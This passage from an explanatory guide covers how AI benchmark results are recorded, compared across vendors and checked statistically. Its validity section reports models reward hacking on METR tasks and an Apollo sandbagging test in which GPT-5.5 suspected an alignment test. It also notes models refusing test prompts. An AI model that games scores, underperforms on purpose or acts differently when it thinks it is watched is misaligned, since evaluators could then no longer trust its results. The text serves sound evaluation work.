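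Only a few fields are compulsory, such as the model, the source, the evaluation software and the score. Contributors must give the date they created the record, but they may leave out the temperature, the budget and the date of the test. Batzner and colleagues kept the list short so that the database could include existing results, few of which come with full settings. As a result, a record can pass the project's automatic check and still lack what a reader needs to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues therefore apply a stricter minimum for repeating a test. They look for the temperature and the maximum output length and, for agents, the harness, the plan of steps and the limits. They do not require the seed or the hardware.

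Detailed records take work to produce, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators have rarely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. Every Eval Ever tries to avoid this work with *converters*, programs that build a record from the logs a harness already keeps. It has converters for three common harnesses: HELM, lm-eval-harness and AISI's Inspect AI. The Inspect AI converter copies the prompt template, tools, limits, retry settings and container configuration. If a model did the scoring, the converter also copies that model's name and instructions when the log contains them.

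Converters can introduce errors. When an lm-eval-harness log has no numerical score for an answer, the converter enters 0 and marks the answer wrong. Anyone who looks only at that score will mistake a missing measurement for a failure. Other converters copy results from public leaderboards, including those of ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis, and cannot recover settings that those leaderboards never published.

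Repeating a test because its record is inadequate also costs money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 results in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000 in model fees, and they consider the lower figure unrealistic. Even the higher figure is probably far too low, because it is based on benchmarks of 1,000 short questions and averages $1.60 per result. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 on CORE-Bench Hard, an agent benchmark in the same database, cost $412.

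The database keeps conflicting results, such as the LLaMA scores mentioned earlier. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, LLaMA 65B got 63.7 with HELM and 48.8 with lm-eval-harness. Each score has its own record, which identifies the harness. Under the project's rules, nobody may overwrite an accepted record. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record and links the two, so people can still check earlier analyses. Maintainers can mark a result as disputed, but they do not decide which of two valid runs is right.

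The format's "evaluator_relationship" field records the evaluator's relation to the developer. Batzner and colleagues describe three values: "first_party" for the model's developer, "third_party" for an independent evaluator and "self" for contributors who ran the test themselves. These categories overlap, since a developer may contribute its own runs. Reuel and colleagues use the same field but list "collaborative" instead of "self".

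Contributors have noticed the ambiguity. The EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, collects 79 open comments on the format. In one, a contributor asks why the field covers only the evaluator's relation to the model and not to the creators of the dataset. An independent run gets the same label whether the benchmark was written by the model's vendor or by an independent group. In another, a contributor points out that people who used no standard harness entered many different things as the harness name, which makes it harder to search for results with matching setups.

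### The same record with three fields missing

If Northgate published the Heron 2 record without the subset, the budget or the number of attempts, the score would still be 61% and most of the record would be intact.

Without the subset, readers cannot compare Heron 2 with a model tested on the full benchmark. PatchYard has 200 tasks, 80 in Python and 120 in another language, C++. A rival called Kestrel scored 50% on all 200, so Heron 2 appears to lead by 11 points. If Heron 2 would solve 40% of the C++ tasks, its overall score would be

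(80 × 0.61 + 120 × 0.40) / 200 = 48.4%

and Kestrel would lead. If Heron 2 would solve 45%, its overall score would be 51.4% and it would lead. With the subset in the record, a reader would know to ask for Kestrel's score on the Python tasks.

Without the budget, readers cannot tell how much Heron 2 improves on the older Heron 1, which scored 52% on the Python tasks with 500,000 tokens per attempt. Some of the 9-point gain may come from Heron 2's larger budget. The transcripts can partly replace the missing field if they record token use. Suppose 212 of the 244 successes needed no more than 500,000 tokens. Heron 2 would then have scored 212 out of 400, or 53%, at the older budget, only one point more than Heron 1. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit, but an agent that is told its budget may work differently.

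Without the number of attempts and the averaging rule, readers cannot compare the score with any single-attempt result. A score of 61% could be the average over all attempts, as it is here, or the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in five tries. If every task had the same chance of success p, and the attempts were independent, the second reading would mean

1 − (1 − p)⁵ = 0.61, so p ≈ 0.17

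The same published number could therefore describe a model that succeeds 61% of the time or one that succeeds 17% of the time.

If Northgate tested several models in one batch and stated that it treated them all alike, readers could still compare those models with one another without knowing the rules.

### Validity checks beside the score

The setup fields describe how the test ran, but a reader also needs to know whether the successes and failures were genuine. OpenAI names five problems that testers should look for in every assessment.

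| Problem | Usual effect on the score | How to look for it | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Raises it | Review successful transcripts for shortcuts | Successes removed, the reasons, and the score before and after |
| Refusals | Lower it | Search the answers for refusals | Number of attempts affected |
| Contamination | Raises it | Test whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it | Whether the tasks were public, and the result of the check |
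| Broken tasks | Lower it, or raise it if they expose the answer | Check reference answers, instructions, files and services | Tasks repaired or removed |
| Deliberate underperformance (*sandbagging*) | Lowers it | Give the model a reason to do badly, then compare its answers and reasoning with ordinary runs | Both results, and any signs that the model recognised the test |

Even a simple check can involve a choice about how to score refusals. If Heron 2 refused 12 of its 400 attempts, its score is 61.0% when Northgate counts refusals as failures and 62.9% when it excludes them. The first figure is useful to a customer, who would also encounter refusals. The second is closer to what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Publishing the number of refusals lets readers calculate either figure.

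Reward hacking can matter far more. Discounting it cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR reviews its results. METR runs each task six times, or about 1,000 runs per model. It uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to flag suspicious runs. Several people then check these and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens. The runs alone could finish in about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and tasks need repair.

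The estimate is sensitive to these decisions because METR doesn't simply average the results. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time t that a human expert would need:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log t)))

The time horizon is exp(a / b), the value of t at which p(t) is 50%. Because the horizon is exponential in a / b, a modest change in the fitted curve can double or halve it. Removing a few successes on long tasks can have this effect, because most models have few such successes.

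The gap was even larger for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the higher figure is far above that limit. The lower figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. When both figures are published with the scoring rule, readers can see how much the result depends on the reviewers' judgement.

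Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model that recognises a test may hide the behaviour the test is meant to detect. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that high scores might cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered almost every question correctly, which is evidence against sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, which the score and final answers alone would not have revealed. The figure was 0% in the versions without the threat. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of what the model would do if it thought the threat was real.

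### Confidential and hazardous details

Publishing every detail of a test setup would sometimes do harm. Private test questions lose their value once they are public, and a working attack on a model's safeguards is useful to attackers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the test. OpenAI likewise makes its list of details subject to security and confidentiality concerns.

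These exceptions are reasonable, but a developer could also use them to hide an embarrassing setup. They rarely justify leaving out basic settings such as the number of attempts or the token budget, which reveal little about a private question and which readers need to interpret the score. When a detail needs protection, Staufer and colleagues suggest redacting it. Readers who see a redaction at least know that the information exists, especially if the tester gives a reason. A blank entry could mean that the tester withheld the detail, forgot it or never recorded it.

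Hashes let a tester commit to a file's contents while keeping the file private. Northgate could publish a hash of its transcripts on the day it releases the score. An auditor who later receives the transcripts can recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody has changed them since. Every Eval Ever has a field that stores a hash of the file of individual answers and the number of rows in it. A matching hash does not show that the answers were genuine or the scoring correct. A hash also hides short, predictable entries poorly, because an outsider can hash every likely value until one matches. Adding a long, secret random string before hashing prevents this.

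Restricted access lets a few outsiders examine material that the public cannot see. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5, which allowed Apollo to find signs that GPT-5.5 recognised its test. Readers then have to trust the outsiders, and the terms of access may weaken that trust, so METR's disclosure that OpenAI had to approve its text is important.

Automatic logging saves work and makes it less likely that someone leaves out an awkward setting. A harness can save its version, prompts, limits and token use while the test runs, and the tester can remove hazardous parts of the log before publication. The harness cannot record decisions that people make outside the software, so someone still has to write down details such as which prompts they tried and abandoned or why they changed a score after reading a transcript.

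## Where the numbers in a comparison table come from

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a table with a column for the new model and columns for its rivals. The company normally runs the tests for its own column. It fills in the others from the rivals' announcements, benchmark authors' leaderboards, independent testers such as Artificial Analysis, and sometimes its own runs of the rival models.

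Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May, lists several sources for the scores in one table. Rival companies reported their own models' scores unless the document notes otherwise. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google ran its own models and copied the other scores from the public leaderboard. For Toolathlon, a test of tool use, the benchmark's creators ran the Gemini models. For MRCR, a long-document test, Google ran every model. For SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, Google ran Gemini in an internal version of its coding harness and listed the results beside scores that rivals had obtained in their own harnesses.

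### Four launches in one week

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made major model announcements the same week, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). All four companies published scores on DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 long software tasks. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The source for Google's table is Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*.

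| Model | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | – | – | 67.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 73.7% | – | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | – | 75.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% |

As Marie points out, the companies' scores for their new models, which appear to put Muse Spark 1.3 first, do not come from one controlled experiment. Anthropic averaged five trials at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort level, which gives every model several chances at a lucky result. Meta used a "max reasoning" setting. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*, customers could not use this setting at launch because Meta was still testing its safety. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores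 75.4, but It Is Still Missing* (2026) reports that DeepSWE's public leaderboard did not include Meta's result on 4 September.

One task is worth about 0.9 points, so Muse Spark's lead over GPT-6 Astra amounts to a task and a half. Repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, described earlier, varied by more than that. The 8-point gap between Muse Spark and Fable 5.1 is harder to attribute to chance. Anthropic reviewed failed attempts and found that DeepSWE's hidden tests sometimes rejected valid work, for example when the model added checks on its inputs. The same tests graded the other models, so this explains the gap only if Fable 5.1 makes more of these additions than they do. Anthropic does not say how many attempts were affected.

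The scores listed for rivals' models also differ slightly between tables. Marie reports that Google and Meta both took their rivals' scores from the public leaderboard, yet Google lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 72.7% and Meta lists it at 73.0%. Google puts Opus 5 ahead of its own Gemini 3.8 Flash, while OpenAI puts Gemini ahead. In both tables, the gap between those two models is less than half a task, so neither table supports ranking them.

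### Different scores for Opus 5

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all included Claude Opus 5 in their comparison tables, as a rival or an older model, but some of its scores differed substantially between tables. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of 108 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, Opus 5 scored 75.4% with partial credit in Anthropic's and Google's tables, 70.2% in OpenAI's and 68.3% in Meta's.

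Anthropic got 75.4% for Opus 5 using the benchmark's August 2026 tasks, the benchmark authors' later corrections, and its own fixes to the task setup and grading scripts. It reran its older models under the same conditions and warned that the results were not directly comparable with those from earlier releases. OpenAI took its 70.2% from the benchmark authors' run on a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and states that this run did not use Anthropic's modified tasks or grading. Meta's 68.3% may come from an older release of the tasks, but this can't be confirmed from its table. Marie reports that Google copied the 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement. Using that score favors Opus 5, but the comparison with Gemini is sound only if Google tested Gemini with the same modified files.

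The scoring rule also affects which model scores higher. In Meta's table, Opus 5 leads Muse Spark 1.3 by 68.3% to 66.9% when tasks earn partial credit. When a task counts only if the agent completes every part of it, Muse Spark leads by 32.0% to 31.4%.

The scores on AutomationBench are even further apart. Shepard and Salimans (2026), who work at the automation software company Zapier, describe the test in *AutomationBench*. It covers office workflows that span several applications, such as an inbox, a calendar and a customer database, and a program checks whether the right data ended up in the right places. In April 2026, the best models scored below 10%. By September, Opus 5 had 26.9% in Anthropic's and OpenAI's tables and 50.3% in Meta's.

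The scores probably differ because the companies used different tasks. Anthropic says its figure comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a private held-out set. The benchmark also has a public set of 600 tasks, which *AssetForge* (2026), a paper on training agents for this kind of work, uses for its evaluation. Meta probably used the public set too. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is also higher in Meta's table (46.7%) than in Anthropic's (19.6%), so the cause is unlikely to be specific to Opus 5. The public tasks may be easier, or developers may have trained their models on similar ones.

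When two tables use different setups, readers can often compare models through a rival that appears in both. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 49.6% in Meta's table and GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% in OpenAI's, and both tables include Opus 5. Muse Spark is 0.7 points behind Opus 5 in Meta's table, while GPT-6 Astra is 14.5 points ahead of it in OpenAI's. GPT-6 Astra is therefore probably the better model at these tasks despite scoring 8 points lower than Muse Spark, assuming the models would rank similarly on both sets of tasks.

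### What the methodology documents disclose

Most of these discrepancies are visible only because the companies published notes on their methods. Anthropic sometimes prints its own result beside the leaderboard's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it got 52.3% for Opus 5 and 42.0% for Fable 5, while the leaderboard had 51.8% and 44.5%. Readers can see from these pairs that Anthropic's setup gives roughly the same results as the public one and did not inflate the older Fable 5's score.

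Copied scores can lose this context. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Vellum recorded OpenAI's Terminal-Bench row with Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5. OpenAI's page now lists 52.6% for Opus 5 and 44.5% for Fable 5, and the Fable 5 score matches the leaderboard rather than Anthropic's figure. OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench-Science, a related set of scientific tasks, lists Anthropic's run of Fable 5.1 (52.6%) alongside the leaderboard's run of Fable 5 (21.4%). The improvement therefore appears to be 31.2 points, but it was 27.9 points in Anthropic's own runs.

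*Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers the first Muse Spark model, from April 2026, explains how Meta chooses rivals' scores. Meta generally reports the higher of a rival's published score and the score from Meta's own run. For coding and agent benchmarks, it uses the published score and runs the test itself only if there isn't one. Meta acknowledges that its agent tools and prompts may not suit other companies' models, so its runs may understate their performance.

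In the same document, Meta discloses that it repaired some tests in SWE-bench Verified. For three of the tasks, even the benchmark's reference solution failed the tests, so no model could have passed by doing the work correctly. Meta fixed those tests, following what Google had done for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also fixed the tests for two other tasks that failed on its own machines because of problems with internet access, which only removed a disadvantage specific to Meta's setup. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so the first three repairs could have added at most 0.6 points to Muse Spark's score. Models tested without those repairs could not have earned these points. Meta named all five tasks, so anyone can recalculate the score without them.

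Some documents also explain missing scores. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think omits GPT-5.2's result on a programming contest because the connection to OpenAI's service kept timing out, and two olympiad results for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model returned empty answers. Counting these failures as wrong answers would have made Gemini look better. The Toolathlon leaderboard does count such failures. Anthropic found that 11 of Claude Opus 4.8's 324 attempts there had produced no record of any work, and the leaderboard had marked them as failures. This helps explain why Opus 4.8 scores 76.2% on the leaderboard and 79.9% in Anthropic's own test. If a company copies the leaderboard score, its table will include the effect of those technical faults.

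### When copying a score is fair

Marie argues that reusing a published score is acceptable if the table identifies its source and the conditions match, and may even be better than running a rival's model in an unfamiliar setup. When the conditions differ, a copied score can still be useful if the company discloses the differences and they are too small to explain the gap between the models' scores.

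OpenAI comes close to this standard in its use of BenchCAD, a test of writing code for three-dimensional designs. It reports 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra and copies Anthropic's figure of 84.3% for Fable 5.1 with tools, which is almost twice that model's score without them. OpenAI notes in a footnote that Anthropic modified the test in three ways. Two of those modifications are now part of the official version. Anthropic used a random sample of 1,000 of the 17,900 designs, and says that such samples have historically come within a point of the full result. The 11.6-point gap is probably real, although the effect of the modifications is unknown.

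A company that reruns its rivals' models can introduce a different bias. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical tasks, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the scorer, whereas Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.8 as the scorer. Both companies adjusted the scores for answer length.

| Model | Anthropic's run | OpenAI's run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.3% | 60.9% |
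| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% | 56.4% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% in OpenAI's run. It leads Fable 5 by 2.5 points using OpenAI's figure for Fable 5, and by 0.1 points using Anthropic's. OpenAI says it followed the benchmark's intended procedure, and using one scorer for all the models is reasonable. But the scorer, like GPT-6 Astra, is an OpenAI model, so a careful table would print both figures for Fable 5.

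Some models are difficult for outsiders to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts and passed others to the less capable Opus 4.8. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three of its science benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions. For such models, the developer's own score may be the only one available.

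### Uneven effort

Copying scores becomes misleading when a company tries to raise its own model's score but gives rival models no similar help. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, is a rare case where two companies describe the same adjustment. Its scorer penalises changes outside the task, even helpful ones. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 made fewer such changes when told to be brief, but it reported the score without that instruction to keep to the official test. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and excessive test files, then listed its 64.5% beside the 63.6% that Fable 5.1 scored without the brevity instruction.

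OpenAI disclosed the full instruction, and says that it resembles one in its coding product and that nobody optimised it for the test. This counts in OpenAI's favour, but the company did not publish GPT-6 Astra's score without the instruction, so readers cannot tell whether the model would still have led.

Uneven effort can also exaggerate a company's progress over its older models. On a new set of software vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, OpenAI's table gives GPT-6 Astra 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, a sevenfold improvement. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a limit of 300 turns lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and that it scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. GPT-6 Astra's score is 3.4 times that figure, but many readers will see only the table.

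Equal effort is harder to define than equal settings, because developers tune their harnesses to their own models. Meta partly corrects for this by using the higher of its own score for a rival model and the rival's published score, so a bad run by Meta doesn't lower the rival's result. This doesn't help if the published score is old or also came from a weak setup.

### Do rankings survive when scores do not?

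Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. One possible reason is that a flawed test may still rank models correctly.

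The September results partly support this idea. The three Claude models finish in the same order on HealthBench Professional whichever company runs the test. Opus 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions of AutomationBench, and on OSWorld 2.0 in both Meta's and OpenAI's tables. Anthropic also cites a finding from DRACO, a test of research reports, that changing the model that did the scoring moved scores by 10 to 25 points but left the order unchanged.

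The order is less stable when the models are close or when a change affects some of them more than others. On HealthBench Professional, for example, Fable 5.1 scored 74.2%, Opus 5 73.4% and Fable 5 68.9% before an adjustment that penalises long answers. The adjustment moves Fable 5 from last place to first. A new version of a benchmark can have a similar effect. In Meta's table, GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 by 88.8% to 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trails it by about 15 points on version 4.0, which has different tasks.

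### Who wrote the test and who ran it

Vendors can influence a comparison by reporting their own scores, by writing the benchmark, or both. A vendor that reports its own score controls the run, including the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts. Writing the benchmark lets a vendor decide what counts as a good model.

| Who wrote the tasks | Who ran the test | Example |
|---|---|---|
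| Outsider | Developer | Meta's 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 on DeepSWE |
| Developer | Developer | Meta's 57.8 for Muse Spark 1.3 on its internal Agentic IF Index |
| Developer | Outsider | Artificial Analysis' rating of 1711 for GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks from OpenAI's GDPval |
| Outsider | Outsider | Zapier's 26.9% for Opus 5 on AutomationBench |

A score is hardest for outsiders to check when the developer wrote the test, ran it and kept the tasks private. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports a success rate above 70% on an internal test of finding software vulnerabilities in 20 programming languages. Nobody outside Google can repeat that test or judge whether 70% is good. A developer's model does not always score highest on the developer's own test. On Meta's Agentic IF Index, which measures how well agents follow instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol (60.5) and Opus 5 (59.1)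 both beat Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

Google DeepMind, a model vendor, wrote the benchmark Humanity's First Exam, which was released on 24 November 2026 and has a public leaderboard. Models are given easy questions, such as school arithmetic, many times and get credit only if they are right every time. As with pass^3 in the first section, small error rates add up. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only about a 90% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

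In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Sol came second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. When one correct answer across repeated tries was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

Google's model came third, which is good evidence that Google did not simply rig the test in its favor. It still matters that Google designed the test, because it decided that consistency on easy questions was worth measuring and chose the number of repeats and the models' reasoning settings. The leaderboard also mixes first-party scores with scores from a competitor. Google tested both its own Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had no control over its model's run, and the tester was not neutral.

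### How accurate are developers' own scores?

Epoch AI found no evidence that developers routinely inflate their results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, Epoch took the best model it had tested itself and compared its own result with the developer's.

| Model | Self-reported score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
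|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch used a z-test, which divides the difference between two scores by the standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary by chance. For GPT-5, the result is

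z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 ≈ 0.55

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.59. If chance alone separated the two scores, a gap at least this large would appear about 59% of the time. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

Six of the eight self-reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and across all eight the self-reported scores averaged 0.7 points higher. This is weak evidence of inflation, since six or more would be higher about 14% of the time if each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's. One of the eight was not strictly self-reported, because Mistral had published no GPQA score for the model and Epoch used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Without that score, six of the remaining seven are higher, and the chance of six or more falls to about 6%.

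A test of this size would miss a modest exaggeration. With a standard error of 2.2 points, a difference is significant only if it exceeds 4.3 points (1.96 × 2.2). OpenAI could have reported 88% for GPT-5 without failing the test. For Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1, the threshold is 6.3 points, and companies often advertise smaller leads than that.

Epoch could probably detect smaller differences between its scores and developers' scores by comparing answers question by question, but developers would have to publish their models' answers. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and much of the standard error probably reflects how much a score would change with a different selection of questions. Epoch and the developer used the same questions, so that uncertainty largely cancels out when their scores are compared.

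The result is still good evidence that large inflation was uncommon on this benchmark. But the harness can have little effect on multiple-choice scores, so the finding may not extend to agent benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0. Epoch warns that its results may not generalise to other benchmarks, and it tested only one model per developer. Its comparison therefore leaves out disputes such as those over OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath and Llama 4 on LMArena. It also cannot detect contamination, because if a model had seen the GPQA questions in training, the developer's score and Epoch's would both be too high and would still agree.

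## Testing on held-out data that the evaluator labels and runs

Epoch AI's GPQA comparison could not detect contamination. An evaluator can guard against it by collecting new cases, deciding the correct answers and running every system on the cases without showing them to the systems' developers. An evaluator who plans to use a system can also draw the cases from the work that system will do.

### Choosing and labelling the cases

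Suppose an insurance company wants software to send each customer email to the right department. A vendor says its system gets 92% right, and the company decides to check the claim on 300 of its own emails.

The company first defines how it will use the system. The system will handle everything that reaches the main inbox, including scanned letters and emails that concern two departments at once. If the vendor got 92% on short typed requests, that figure may be accurate but of little use for predicting how well the system will handle the company's own inbox.

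Next, the company takes a random sample of recent emails, since staff who picked cases by hand would probably favour clear ones. Related cases add less information than unrelated ones. If the 300 emails came from 100 customers who wrote three each, and the system's results on one customer's emails had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score would be 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2 times as large as with 300 unrelated emails, so the sample would give only as much information as 150 unrelated emails. A random sample also contains few rare cases. If 1% of emails mention a legal deadline, the sample will have about three of them, so the company needs an extra sample of such emails and should report that score separately.

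Two employees then label every email without seeing each other's labels or any system's output. They agree on 264 of the 300, or 88%. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people who guessed would sometimes pick the same department. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. If pₑ is 28%, κ is 0.60 / 0.72, or about 0.83, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A much lower value often means that the instructions are vague and the employees should start again with better ones. Here, a third person settles the 36 disputed emails. If that person sides with each employee half the time, each employee's labels match the final ones in 94% of cases. A system that scored 94% would therefore be about as accurate as the people who set the answers.

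Before any system runs, the company writes down the scoring rule, including what happens when a system names two departments, refuses or doesn't respond. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can unintentionally favour one system. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows how the rule can affect a score. When Epoch ran a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, 21 of the 290 attempts failed because of connection errors, even after at least ten retries. Epoch marked them as incorrect and the model scored 10%. Leaving them out would have given about 11%.

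The company can try out prompts on a separate batch of emails. Using the 300 test cases for this would partly fit the prompt to those cases and make the score too high. The company then runs every system with the same setup and records that setup in the detail described earlier. It also keeps a list of everyone who has received the cases. If some cases leak, it removes them, recalculates every system's score on the rest and draws replacements from newer emails.

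### Checking a claim of 92%

The vendor's system gets 243 of the 300 emails right, which is 81%. The standard error is

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 300) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about ±4.4 points, so it runs from 76.6% to 85.4%. The vendor's 92% is far outside it. If the system really got 92% of such emails right, it would average 276 correct answers on samples of this size, and 243 would be about seven standard errors too low.

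Wrong labels are also unlikely to explain the gap. For a system with a true accuracy of 92% to score 81%, about 12% of the labels would have to be wrong. That is 36 emails, the same as the number of disputed ones, so the third person would have had to settle every dispute wrongly. (Both employees may also have made the same mistake on some emails, which their agreement rate cannot reveal.)

The vendor may have used easier emails, a better prompt, a more generous scoring rule or emails that its system had seen in training. The company cannot tell from its test which explanation is correct, but it can use the result to plan. With 10,000 emails a day, it should expect about 1,900 to go to the wrong department, rather than the 800 implied by the vendor's figure.

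Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cases. An interval of ±2 points would need about 1,480 labelled emails.

### Comparing two systems on the same cases

A second system gets 255 emails right, or 85%. If the two systems had worked on separate samples, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be 3.1 points, and chance could easily explain the difference. But both systems handled the same emails, so an unusually hard sample would have lowered both scores. The company can account for this by comparing the two systems' results on each email.

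| | Second system right | Second system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First system right | 234 | 9 |
| First system wrong | 21 | 36 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the 30 emails that one system got right and the other got wrong. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on any of those emails, and a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would happen about 4% of the time. The standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 points, so the second system is probably better, though perhaps only slightly.

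The two totals are not enough for this test. If there had been 90 emails that only one system got right, split 51 to 39, the totals could still be 255 and 243, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on the task

The company wants to know how the system will do on future emails, and the 300 test emails are useful only as a guide to that. NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

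The two have different standard errors. Let pᵢ be the chance that the system gets email i right, and suppose it handles each of n emails K times. Then

variance for benchmark accuracy = W / (nK)

variance for generalized accuracy = B / n + W / (nK)

where W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), a measure of how inconsistent the system is on the same email, and B is the variance of pᵢ from one email to another. Suppose the system always gets 225 of the 300 emails right, always gets 30 wrong and gets each of the other 45 right 40% of the time. Its average is 81%, W is 0.036 and B is about 0.118.

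| Runs per email | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 0.5 points | 2.0 points |

Running the system five times makes the company much surer of how it does on these 300 emails but hardly any surer of how it will do on the next 300. For that, the company needs more emails. The simple formula used for the 81% gives the right standard error for generalized accuracy but overstates it for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A leaderboard that reports intervals only for benchmark accuracy can therefore suggest a real difference between two models whose order might reverse on a new set of questions.

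Keller and colleagues also test a method called a *generalized linear mixed model*. In its simplest form,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the system + easiness of the question

and the easiness of the questions follows a bell curve. The method gave narrower intervals than simple averages in their analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks, though it relies on more assumptions about the data. It also estimates how hard each question is, which helps evaluators find faulty ones. On GPQA Diamond, the estimates had little relation to the difficulty labels that the question writers had chosen. On two parts of another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, the models averaged about 83%, but their answers to the same question varied more on a logic task than on word problems about tables. A user who needs consistent answers would want to know this.

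None of these methods extends a result to a different kind of case. Results from a random sample of September's emails are weak evidence of how the system will perform in the week after a hurricane, when far more customers write about flooded houses.

### Two earlier tests on fresh data

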